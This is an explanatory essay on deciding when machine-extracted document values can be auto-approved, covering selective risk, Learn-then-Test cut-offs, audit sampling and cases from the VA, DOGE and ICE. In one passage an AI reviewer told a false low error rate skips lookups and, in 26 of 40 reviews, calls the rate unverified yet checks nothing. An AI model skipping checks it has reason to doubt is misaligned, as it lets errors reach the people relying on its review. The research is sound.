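Agreement between two readers is one piece of evidence that an extracted value is right. Others include the model's token probabilities, a match with the OCR text and a sum that adds up. For each value, software has to use all this evidence to decide whether to approve the value without review or send it to a person.

### Coverage and selective risk

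*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference for systems that may decline to answer, measures such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of all values that the system approves. Selective risk is the share of approved values that are wrong.

Suppose a system returns 10,000 values, 200 of them wrong, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It approves every value that scores at or above a cut-off. The numbers are invented:

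| Cut-off | Approved | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 90 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.97 | 7,000 | 28 | 70% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 8 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2 | 5% | 0.4% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. A company picks a point on it, trading clerks' time against errors.

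Raising the cut-off can never increase coverage, but as Lonkar points out, it doesn't always lower the risk. In the last row, two high-scoring errors among only 500 values make the risk twice as high as in the row above.

### From past extractions to a cut-off

A company first labels past extractions as right or wrong by comparing them with the ground truth. It uses some of these to train a small scoring model, which predicts from the evidence whether a value is right. It then runs the scoring model on other labelled documents, the calibration set, and uses the results to choose a cut-off score. The system automatically approves new values that score at or above the cut-off, and clerks check the rest.

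The scoring model looks more accurate on the documents it trained on than on new ones, so using the same documents to train it and to set the cut-off makes the cut-off too low. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured the effect on about 6,900 fields from receipts, with a 10% limit on the error rate among approved fields. When both steps used the same fields, the system approved 41.6% of new fields, and 12.7% of those were wrong. It exceeded the limit in 38 of 40 random splits of the documents. When each step used separate documents, the system approved 26.6% of new fields, and 9.2% of those were wrong.

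The score also needs fine gradations, because a cut-off accepts or rejects all values with the same score together.

### Learn-then-Test

The lowest cut-off in the table that meets a 1% limit is 0.90, but its true error rate could easily be 1.1%, because 90 errors in 9,000 values is only a sample. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the lowest one that passes makes a lucky result even more likely.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice into a series of statistical tests. The company first sets an error limit α and a failure probability δ. For each cut-off, the hypothesis under test is that the true selective risk is above α. If the cut-off approves n calibration values and k of them are wrong, the test calculates

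p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p is evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

Let α be 1% and δ be 10%. At the cut-offs 0.99 and 0.97, p is less than one in a million, so both pass. At 0.90, p is 53%, so that cut-off fails, even though its measured risk is exactly 1%. It would have passed with 77 errors or fewer.

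Each additional test is another chance for a bad cut-off to pass by luck. The company can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of cut-offs. Alternatively, it can use fixed-sequence testing, which means deciding the order in advance, usually from strict to lenient, testing each cut-off at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. Starting at 0.99, the company would end up with a cut-off of 0.97 and 70% coverage. If it started at 0.999, it would stop at once and approve nothing, because two errors in 500 values give a p of 12%.

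The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the true selective risk at the chosen cut-off is no more than 1%. This leaves at most a 10% chance of choosing a cut-off that exceeds the limit, which is different from 10% of values being wrong. If 100 companies each drew their own calibration set and followed this procedure, we would expect no more than about ten to choose a cut-off with a true selective risk above 1%. The guarantee doesn't limit how far above 1% the risk could be in those cases. The true selective risk is a long-run rate, so the error rate in a single month's invoices can exceed it by chance.

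Learn-then-Test works with any score. A useless score leaves little or no coverage, but it doesn't break the error limit. However, the calibration values must be independent draws from the same population as the new ones. When that holds, the method does well in practice. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested closely related methods on language models' answers to text tasks, drawing calibration and test examples from the same datasets. With the most productive method, only 1 of 409 certified settings broke its limit on the test data.

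### The OCBC bank study

In September 2026 Jin and colleagues applied the whole procedure to financial documents. They used two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and three public collections:

| Collection | Documents tested | Types of field | Values counted as correct (Qwen / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE, real invoices | 500 | 19 | 51.7% / 53.8% |
| FATURA, synthetic invoices | 200 | 14 | 60.2% / 63.9% |
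| VRDU, advertising order forms | 200 | 9 | 63.3% / 63.7% |

The system takes 34 measurements of each extracted value, in three groups. The perception group concerns whether the text is legible and was read correctly. It includes the sharpness and height of the print, how much the value differs from a separate OCR reading, the share of easily confused characters such as 5 and S, and the model's stated confidence.

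The layout group measures whether the value is where that field usually appears. The system divides the page into a 32 by 32 grid, marks the squares that contain text, and retrieves the 50 past pages with the most similar pattern. It then measures the distance from the value to the nearest label and compares it with the distance for the same field on the retrieved pages. On the Calder Paper invoice, Tern Street Clinic would get a poor layout score as the seller if earlier invoices had the seller's name in the letterhead. If there are no similar pages, the system uses the field's usual position across the whole collection.

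The validation group consists of format rules, check digits, sums and a check of whether the other model returned the same value. A classifier made of 200 small decision trees combines all the signals into one probability that the value is correct. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability, but approves it automatically only if that probability reaches the cut-off.

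The combined score ranked correct values above wrong ones far better than the models' own signals did. The table gives the AUROC, with Qwen before Gemini:

| Score | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over five runs | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.629 / 0.560 |
| Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.597 / 0.550 |
| Three groups combined | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |
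| The same, with both models | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |

The difference in coverage was larger still:

| Collection and score | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE, stated confidence | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.6% / 0.1% | 12.2% / 0.6% |
| DocILE, three groups | 20.7% / 21.4% | 39.3% / 42.6% | 58.0% / 61.1% |
| DocILE, both models | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| FATURA, stated confidence | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 7.0% | 0.4% / 18.1% |
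| FATURA, three groups | 62.4% / 66.6% | 66.3% / 70.5% | 74.8% / 79.5% |
| FATURA, both models | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| VRDU, stated confidence | 1.5% / 0.1% | 2.9% / 0.1% | 10.4% / 0.2% |
| VRDU, three groups | 25.7% / 35.9% | 60.5% / 66.9% | 78.7% / 79.7% |
| VRDU, both models | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

As in the ExtractConf study, the combined score had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled fields and the models' own signals were not. That advantage doesn't fully explain such a large gap, and a company using these two models could still approve almost nothing automatically based on their stated confidence.

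### How much the bank's result is worth

On real invoices, a 5% error limit allows 28.1% coverage. Of 10,000 fields, the system would approve 2,810, including up to about 140 wrong values, and clerks would check the other 7,190. Few accounts departments would accept 140 unnoticed errors. The limit looks strict only because nearly half of all the values counted as wrong. A system with a 2% error rate could approve everything and still meet the 5% limit. The study has no results for limits such as 0.5% or 0.1%, which are closer to what is required for payments.

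Some simple arithmetic shows what the looser limits achieve. Kotte derives the highest coverage that any method can reach. Let μ be the share of all values that are wrong, and p the share approved. The approved part contains at most αp errors, and the reviewed part can't contain more than 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

p ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α).

For Qwen on FATURA, the maximum share of values that could be approved automatically at a 5% error limit is 60.2 / 0.95, or 63.4%. The system approved 62.4%, so it separated correct values from incorrect ones almost perfectly on these clean synthetic pages. On DocILE, the maximum was 54.4%, and the system approved 20.7%.

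Raising the error limit on FATURA to 20% increased coverage to 74.8%, although only 60.2% of all values were correct. At least 14.6 of every 100 values were therefore approved but wrong, compared with at most 3.1 under the 5% limit. So of the 12.4 additional approvals per 100 values, at least 11.5 were errors.

The same figures raise doubt about the guarantee. If 14.6 of 74.8 approved values were wrong, the selective risk was at least 19.5%, which leaves almost no safety margin below the error limit. Jin and colleagues give neither the failure probability (δ) nor the size of the calibration set. But even if all 1,850 FATURA values had been used for calibration, Learn-then-Test with δ set to 10% would have accepted a cut-off with this coverage only if its measured risk was 18.6% or less. The coverage figures are therefore probably closer to points on the measured curve than to cut-offs with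 a 90% guarantee.

An error limit also depends on what counts as an error. Names had to match the reference exactly, apart from capitals, accents and punctuation. The rule for dates was much looser, requiring only two matching components, such as the month and the year. Under that rule, reading the date on the Calder Paper invoice as 8 June 2026 instead of the printed 3 June 2026 would count as correct. A 5% error limit based on this rule therefore doesn't protect against misread days. It doesn't cover omitted fields either, since the system has no value to score.

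The paper's four worked examples show which errors the system handles well. In each, one model had a stated confidence of at least 90% in a wrong value, and the other model was right:

| Field | Wrong value | Its score | Score of the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed customer | Company making the payment | 0.145 | 0.953 |
| Issue date | Print date from the footer | 0.083 | 0.943 |
| Vendor | Name plus a radio station's call sign | 0.178 | 0.954 |
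| Vendor | Employee requesting the purchase | 0.351 | 0.803 |

Three of these values came from the wrong place on the page, one included too much text, and none had a misread digit. Layout evidence is ideal for catching a value from the wrong place, but if an amount is misread from the right place, the evidence counts in favour of accepting it.

The rule checks added little because, as Jin and colleagues explain, the errors were well formed and no field had usable check digits. By their estimate, layout accounted for 49% of the classifier's decisions, perception for 39% and validation for 12%. Within validation, agreement between the models stood out. These shares describe how the classifier used its inputs and don't measure how much worse it would do without them.

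### Errors that cluster in documents

Learn-then-Test treats every calibration value as independent evidence. But one blurred receipt can cause errors in ten fields. Gurram found that this clustering roughly halved the information in the calibration set.

Gurram's main experiment shows how a stronger guarantee reduces coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the OCR text of 800 receipts, and 49.0% counted as correct. All four rows below have an error limit of 10%, and the last three have a δ of 10%. The first row also uses a better scoring model than the others, so the guarantee does not account for the whole drop in coverage.

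| Guarantee | Coverage | Selective risk | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average only | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Learn-then-Test, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Learn-then-Test by document | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

A guarantee that holds on average can still leave nearly half of the companies relying on it over their error limit. The strictest version, which treats each document as one independent unit, approved no values in almost half of the splits. More labelled documents should help, because 800 receipts provide only 800 independent units, however many fields they contain.

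The labels overstated the number of errors here as well. Three people independently checked 149 approved fields from a variant of the first row and found two wrong, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.8%. Of the receipt fields that the automatic scoring marked wrong, 21% were correct. More accurate labels might therefore have allowed much more coverage under the same limit.

### Accepting only stable readings

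Some methods need no labelled documents. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model read the original image and four copies that are slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. The system releases the most common reading if at least half of the usable readings match it exactly and the others are not too different. Otherwise it withholds the text.

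They tested three small models on short pieces of text in photographs. The system released 89.0 to 96.2% of readings and removed most of the severe errors, meaning readings that need at least twice as many edits to correct as the true text has characters. With LLaVA-Phi3, 0.03% of released readings on one test set had a severe error, compared with about 2% when a cut-off on token probability released a similar share of readings.

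Errors that large are usually runaway text, which is easy to see. On that set, 23% of the LLaVA-Phi3 readings that the system released still did not match the true text exactly. Suppose the model reads 1,290.00 from three of the five copies of the Calder Paper invoice and 1,240.00 from the other two. The majority is large enough and the strings differ by only one character in eight, so the system would release the wrong amount. Gong and colleagues present the method as an empirical control without a formal guarantee. Five readings also take about 4.5 times as long as one.

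### New templates and changed models

A guarantee from Learn-then-Test applies to one extraction model, one scoring model, one cut-off and one population of documents. If only the mix of documents changes, and the company knows how, it can reweight the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this correction for a related method, weighting each calibration example by how much more or less common its kind has become. For example, if values from phone photos rise from 5% to 20% of the total and the rest come from clean scans, each photo value in the calibration set counts four times and each scan value about 0.84 times. Weighting can't correct for a template that is missing from the calibration set.

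Patel and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on synthetic cheques, where it reached an F1 of 0.983. On 400 Indian-style cheques with a new template, its F1 fell to 0.593. The model's training examples were all from 2024, and it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one of the 400 cheques.

General-purpose models handle new layouts better. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* reports that an older classifier's precision fell from 91.86% on familiar templates to 67.20% on a new one, while Gemini and Mistral reached 95.24% and 91.50% on templates that differed from their examples. This is good evidence that extraction can stay accurate on a new layout. The approval cut-off may still fail, because it also depends on how the scores behave.

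Kotte calibrated cut-offs on one text dataset, such as names in news reports, and applied them to another, such as names in social media posts. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 runs. The datasets differed severely, and 40 to 84% of all answers on the new data were wrong. A new supplier's invoice would rarely differ that much from the invoices used for calibration.

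Jin and colleagues argue that new templates are rare at a bank, and that a person would review them anyway because the layout evidence is weak until the index contains a few examples. This argument is reasonable for the layout score, but they report no separate error rate for unfamiliar templates.

An updated model can break the limit even if it makes no more errors than before. Suppose that after an update, 200 of the 10,000 values are still wrong, but every value that used to score at least 0.90 now scores at least 0.97. At the old cut-off of 0.97, the system now approves 9,000 values, including 90 errors, instead of 7,000 values, including 28 errors. The selective risk has risen from 0.4% to 1.0%, but an accuracy test would show no change.

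Studies of other tasks have found such effects. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that an old threshold can fail badly after further training, but that a new threshold set for the retrained model works. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the share of decisions that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when moving to a new version of a judge model than when rerunning the old one. Recalibrating on a fixed set of examples partly fixed the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing if reliability drops.

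Clerks check only the values below the cut-off, so the company learns about errors there but not among the approved values. Unless someone also samples the approved values, the selective risk can rise without the company noticing.

### Limits for whole documents and costly fields

A 5% error limit per field could leave at least one error in 34% of fully approved eight-field invoices if errors are independent. Keeping that share below 1% no matter how errors cluster requires a limit of 0.125% per field.

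Field coverage can also overstate the work saved. If the system approves seven fields and sends one to a clerk, the clerk still has to open the invoice. At 28.1% coverage, if approvals were independent, only about one eight-field invoice in 26,000 would need no review. Approvals cluster, so the real share would be much higher, but Jin and colleagues report coverage only by field.

A limit on the average error rate does not specially protect the fields where errors do the most harm. Suppose the 2,810 approved values include 300 bank account numbers, 90 of them wrong, and 2,510 easier values with 50 errors. The overall selective risk is just under 5%, so the limit holds, although 30% of the approved account numbers are wrong. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can hide a high error rate in one kind of field, and recommends a separate limit for each critical kind.

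A separate limit for each field requires far more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of approved account numbers are wrong, a company needs about 2,995 independent examples with no errors. The 500 DocILE invoices, with one account number each and no errors, could show only that the rate is below about 0.6%. The failure probabilities also add up. If each of eight fields has a δ of 10%, the chance that at least one limit fails can be as high as 80%. Keeping that chance to at most 10% requires a δ of 1.25% per field, which means more labelled examples or lower coverage. Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as separate for each type of field, but they report a single coverage figure per collection.

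The cut-off can also depend directly on the cost of a mistake. In Lonkar's model, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed value still has a probability r of being wrong. Review is worthwhile if the probability q that the extracted value is right satisfies

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a review costs 0.50 and leaves 0.1% of values wrong. If a wrong account number costs 1,000, a clerk should check every account number whose probability of being correct is below 99.85%. If a wrong delivery date costs 10, the cut-off is 94.9%. A single cut-off for both fields would either waste clerks' time on delivery dates or let too many doubtful account numbers through.

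## What trust in a production system can rest on

An approval cut-off that once met its error limit can stop meeting it without anyone noticing. An organisation therefore needs to know the system's current rate of escaped errors, meaning wrong values that pass every check and get used. Trust is warranted when the organisation relies on the system as much as that measured rate justifies. A rate of 0.5% might justify accepting delivery dates unread, but not bank account numbers. A company trusts its system too little, and wastes its clerks' time, if it still has them retype every delivery date after measuring one escaped error in 10,000.

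Confidence in a system can also grow simply because it has run for a year without complaints. This confidence isn't based on measurement, and if errors stay hidden, it grows as fast for a bad system as for a good one.

### What a lack of complaints shows

The case against relying on silence runs as follows:

1. Most wrong values look like right ones.
2. People therefore notice few of them, so a lack of noticed errors says little about how many there are.
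3. Only deliberate checking against the source document can therefore support trust.

A wrong value usually looks right on its own, especially if it is a number, because nearly every misread digit produces another ordinary number. Errors can be easier to spot in a large batch. The cheque-reading model that returned 06/05/2024 for all 400 cheques gave a plausible date each time, but anyone who sorted the column would have seen the problem.

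A lack of complaints is stronger evidence of accuracy when errors are more likely to be reported. Suppose Tern Street Clinic uses 10,000 extracted values a month, 100 of them wrong. If each error has a 1% chance of leading to a complaint, the clinic has a 37% chance of receiving none that month (0.99 to the hundredth power). A year without complaints would be very unlikely, so a long period without any is some evidence of a low error rate. But the chance of a complaint can be far below 1%. The Xerox scanners altered digits for eight years before anyone traced the fault.

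A small number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Twelve in a year could mean 1,200 errors that each had a 1% chance of being reported, or 24 that each had a 50% chance. Complaints are also a biased sample. If the clinic pays Calder Paper 1,190.00 instead of 1,240.00, the supplier will probably ask for the rest, but it has less reason to write if the clinic pays 1,290.00.

Several things besides checking values against the source can support trust. Check digits, sums and second readers all remove errors, and a good benchmark result is a reason to expect few. But to estimate how many errors remain among the clinic's own values, someone has to compare a sample of those values with the pages.

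### From fields to documents

That comparison can count wrong fields or documents with at least one wrong field. As with the eight-field invoices earlier, small error rates per field add up. If a system gets 99% of fields right and its errors are independent, 82% of 20-field documents will be fully correct. That share could be as low as 80%, if no two errors fall in the same document, or as high as 99%, if all the fields in a document are always right or wrong together.

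A company that pays whole invoices should therefore audit whole invoices, which also shows how much the errors cluster.

### Audit sampling

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen values all turn out correct is

(1 − p)^n.

At an error rate of 1%, 299 checks would all come back clean slightly less than 5% of the time. So 299 clean checks support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes the 2,995 clean checks mentioned earlier. A common shortcut is that n clean checks support an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate.

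If the audit finds errors, the same claim needs a larger sample:

| Errors found | Checks needed to support 1% | Checks needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The organisation must fix the sample size in advance, because extending the audit until the results look good invalidates the confidence level. It should also allow for a few errors, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 checks without an error.

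These numbers hold only if the checks are independent and the auditor notices every error. Fields from the same invoice can share errors, so ten fields from each of 30 invoices are not 300 independent checks. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template can share errors too. If auditors caught only 82% of wrong values, as the online workers did with altered digits in emissions figures, 299 apparently clean checks would support a limit of about 1.2%. Blind re-entry makes auditors less likely to miss errors, as it does for clerks.

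The sample must include automatically approved values. In the earlier invented example with a cut-off of 0.97, the system approved 7,000 values, including 28 errors, and sent clerks 3,000 values with 172 errors. The clerks' corrections show an error rate of 5.7% among the values they reviewed. That figure would be the same if the approved values contained 280 errors instead of 28.

One such audit examined a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system that reads scanned death certificates and claim forms, applies fixed rules, and can grant monthly payments to a veteran's survivors with no human involvement. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) sampled 160 of about 8,100 automatic grants made in one year. Half were cases in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, because early tests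 had suggested more mistakes in those cases. The auditors then weighted the two halves to represent all the grants.

The audit found payment errors in nine of the 160 cases it sampled. Its best estimate for the year was 418 errors, or about 5% of grants, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713 (1.5 to 8.8%). Its best estimate of improper payments, including both overpayments and underpayments, was $6.7 million. The headline figures, at least 2% of grants and $2.7 million, are cautious lower limits. The sample was large enough to show that the system had a problem, but too small to measure it precisely.

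An audit result also stops applying when the system changes. Lonkar recommends requalifying a system after a change to the model, prompt, image processing, schema, validation rules or approval threshold, and after a new document template appears. The VA planned to move its death claims to a new platform in April 2026, so the 5% estimate does not apply to the new system. Automatic monitoring can detect blurrier documents or unfamiliar templates. But as Lonkar points out, these signals can only prompt a new audit, because they do not show whether the extracted values are right.

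Small regular samples help between changes, though they can be slow to reveal a rise in errors. If the clinic checks 25 random values a week and an unannounced model update raises the error rate to 5%, the clinic still has a 28% chance of finding no errors in the first week.

### When the reference is wrong

An audit compares the system's output with a reference, which can itself contain errors. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a test that had this problem. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, had Gemini Flash 3.5 transcribe a 317-page Canadian public report. The reference was the PDF's embedded text layer, the hidden text that screen readers use. The two versions differed in 3.34% of about 70,000 words of prose.

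Most of the differences came from the text layer. It contained about 478 words with stray hyphens from line breaks, and about 175 cases of capitals turned into lowercase letters, such as "COvID-19". The testers checked the printed page by eye and found that only four differences came from the model. Three were silent corrections, such as "them" for a misprinted "theme", and one changed the surname Mae to "Mac".

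Here the faulty reference made the model look much worse than it was, but a faulty reference can also hide errors. If an extraction system reads the text layer of an emailed invoice and the auditor copies the reference value from the same layer, a fault in that layer will appear in both values and count as correct. The auditor should therefore look at the page as printed. Lonkar adds that two people should independently annotate critical fields and record their disagreements.

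The test also supports drawing a new sample after changing the prompt. When the testers told Gemini to copy the text exactly, it made zero to two small changes per run instead of four, and these differed between runs. Other systems repeated their errors. The conversion program Marker turned "denturist" into "dentist" in all seven runs, and Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in all five. The test covered one document and left out tables and short paragraphs, where most invoice fields would be, so its low error counts don't apply to invoices.

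### When checking pays

Checking every value costs time, and at some error rate it costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out that rate by treating a check as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error that the checker finds, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, which saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

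q > κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error takes up 600. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. It depends only on the ratios between these times, so it would be the same for an invoice on which finding an error takes half a minute, repairing it takes one minute, and an escaped error takes up an hour.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
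|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |

Above the threshold, the share of escaped errors stays at 0.85% however good the model is, because sensible reviewers spend less time checking a better model. Reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 2% therefore saves time, but the same share of errors escapes. Fewer escape when errors are easier to find. Halving κ, for instance by showing the relevant part of the page beside each value, would halve the threshold to 0.42%.

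The constant rate depends on the assumption that a search can always miss something. An invoice with eight fields is short enough to check completely, so a careful clerk could do better than the model predicts.

An organisation has to measure its error rate to know it. Lijo calculates that it needs 352 clean audits to confirm that the rate is below 0.85%, the threshold at which it can stop checking. More serious errors lower the threshold and require many more audits. If a wrong bank account number led to a loss of 3,000 minutes and the other invoice figures stayed the same, the threshold would be about 0.017%, and confirming it would take about 18,000 clean audits. For such fields, it may take less work to keep checking than to prove that checking is unnecessary.

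The model can also be used to estimate the harm from misplaced trust. If a checker believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is high enough that the checker still does some checking, each draft takes about 12 minutes less, but the total loss, including later damage, rises by 33.5 minutes. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are adds only about 7 minutes to the loss.

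Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote briefs with nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each brief with a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

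In one set of 40 briefs, 30% had an error. No wrong figure got through when Lijo told the reviewing model the true rate. When told the rate was 3%, the model made seven fewer lookups per brief on average, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, or three-quarters of those that had one. By the time estimates in its instructions, the skipped lookups saved an average of 21 minutes and led to 135 minutes of later damage per brief. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

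The reviewer acted consistently with the error rate it had been given, since 3% is below the break-even point. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The failure therefore came more from the false error rate than from the reviewer's judgement, which is a good reason to measure the rate.

Measurement can justify less checking. When no errors were planted, Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs. If those briefs count as independent, its error rate was below 2.1% at 95% confidence, so review was not worth its cost at these prices. The independence assumption is generous, because the briefs covered only 20 sets of filings.

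This is one independent author's model, tested on one AI reviewer that knew the exact costs. The experiment did not involve people, who may respond differently to a stated error rate.

### Real errors and who paid for them

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote an AI tool to identify VA contracts that the government could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and reported in June that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000.

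In a companion article, ProPublica explains that the tool sometimes had an outdated version of the contract, and that the model sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Although a single $34 million contract is plausible, a simple count of repeated amounts would have exposed the problem, because it is implausible that a thousand contracts would share that value. The correct amounts were also available in public databases.

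The consequences of the wrong amounts are less clear. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But the tool flagged contracts mostly because it classified them as not directly supporting patient care, and ProPublica does not tie any cancellation to a misread amount. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the amounts and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

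A case from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a more direct effect. In autumn 2025, an AI tool for reading résumés classed recruits with no police background as experienced officers, according to an NBC News report relayed in The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. Gizmodo explains that experienced officers took four weeks of online training, while other recruits were supposed to take an eight-week course in person. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that ICE reportedly found the error, reread the résumés by hand and sent the affected recruits for more training. The tool misclassified people rather than miscopying a value, but "experienced officer" is as plausible an entry as a wrong invoice total, and correcting it meant rereading the source.

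Most of the payment errors that the auditors describe in the VA's death claims came from faulty rules rather than misread documents. For example, the system did not always verify that a claimant was eligible. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a family that was approved for $22,692 within two days, although hypertension had been confused with pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

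Human approval does not always prevent such errors. Another VA system collected blood pressure readings into summaries for staff, who made the final decisions. Fox News reports that incomplete summaries led to several wrong decisions, and *Automating The Backlog* (2025) cites a 2023 audit that found errors in about 27% of the records it reviewed. According to FedScoop, a VA official later told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) investigated an allegation that one employee was approving hundreds of disability decisions a day "blindly". *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees said in November 2026 that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay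 or deny benefits.

The best-documented cases come from government, where inspectors can demand the files and publish what they find. A company that overpays a supplier has little reason to announce it, so the lack of public cases from finance is weak evidence that such errors are rare there. FedScoop reports that the VA gave clinical staff AI chat tools with only a limited ability to monitor errors. Those tools do not extract fields, but without adequate monitoring, the VA has no measured error rate to base its trust on.

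In these cases, much of the burden fell on people who had no say in how much checking was done. A veteran waits for a delayed benefit, and a recruit has to go back for training. Lijo's formula shows how this can distort decisions. Suppose a company misreads a value on an invoice and loses 60 minutes as a result, while its suppliers and customers lose another 540. If a check takes half a minute and a repair takes one minute, the company would stop checking at an error rate of 0.85% if it counted only its own lost time, but at 0.08% if it counted everyone's.

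### Weighting errors by harm

An error rate that counts every field equally also ignores these costs. Suppose one system gets 80 delivery dates wrong on 1,000 invoices, and each error costs 10. Another makes 40 errors on the same invoices, but ten are in bank account numbers and cost 1,000 each, while the other 30 are in delivery dates. The second system makes half as many errors, but they cost almost 13 times as much in total (10,300 against 800).

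Lonkar proposes five classes of field, from C0 for cosmetic text to C4 for anything critical to safety, compliance or the law. Amounts and identities that matter financially are usually C3. The class depends on how the organisation uses the value. A date might be C2 in a search index but C4 if it sets a legal filing deadline. The weighted error is

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of field i, and eᵢ is 1 if the field is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because this average can still hide critical errors, Lonkar keeps the separate limits for critical fields. A system meets such a limit only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its error rate is below it, so a small clean sample is not enough.

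The VA auditors reported errors that changed a payment separately from legal and procedural deficiencies. At least 8,000 of the roughly 8,100 automatic grants had some legal or procedural deficiency, but many of these deficiencies were incomplete lists of evidence or details in the wrong order, so a combined count would have made almost every decision look faulty. The VA's own checklist for automated claims covered incorrect data extraction and wrong decisions, but not all the legally required contents of the letters to families, so its reviews could not measure failures in the contents it left out, however many claims were sampled.

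Lonkar's framework is theoretical, and no data yet show that it predicts real losses better than an ordinary error rate. Its results also depend on who chooses the weights. Lonkar recommends that an organisation's business, control and risk managers define the losses and fix the weights before anyone sees the test results, so that they cannot adjust the weights to suit a favoured system. But this leaves out suppliers, patients and benefit claimants, and managers who count only their own organisation's losses will set the weights too low for the errors that hurt those people most.
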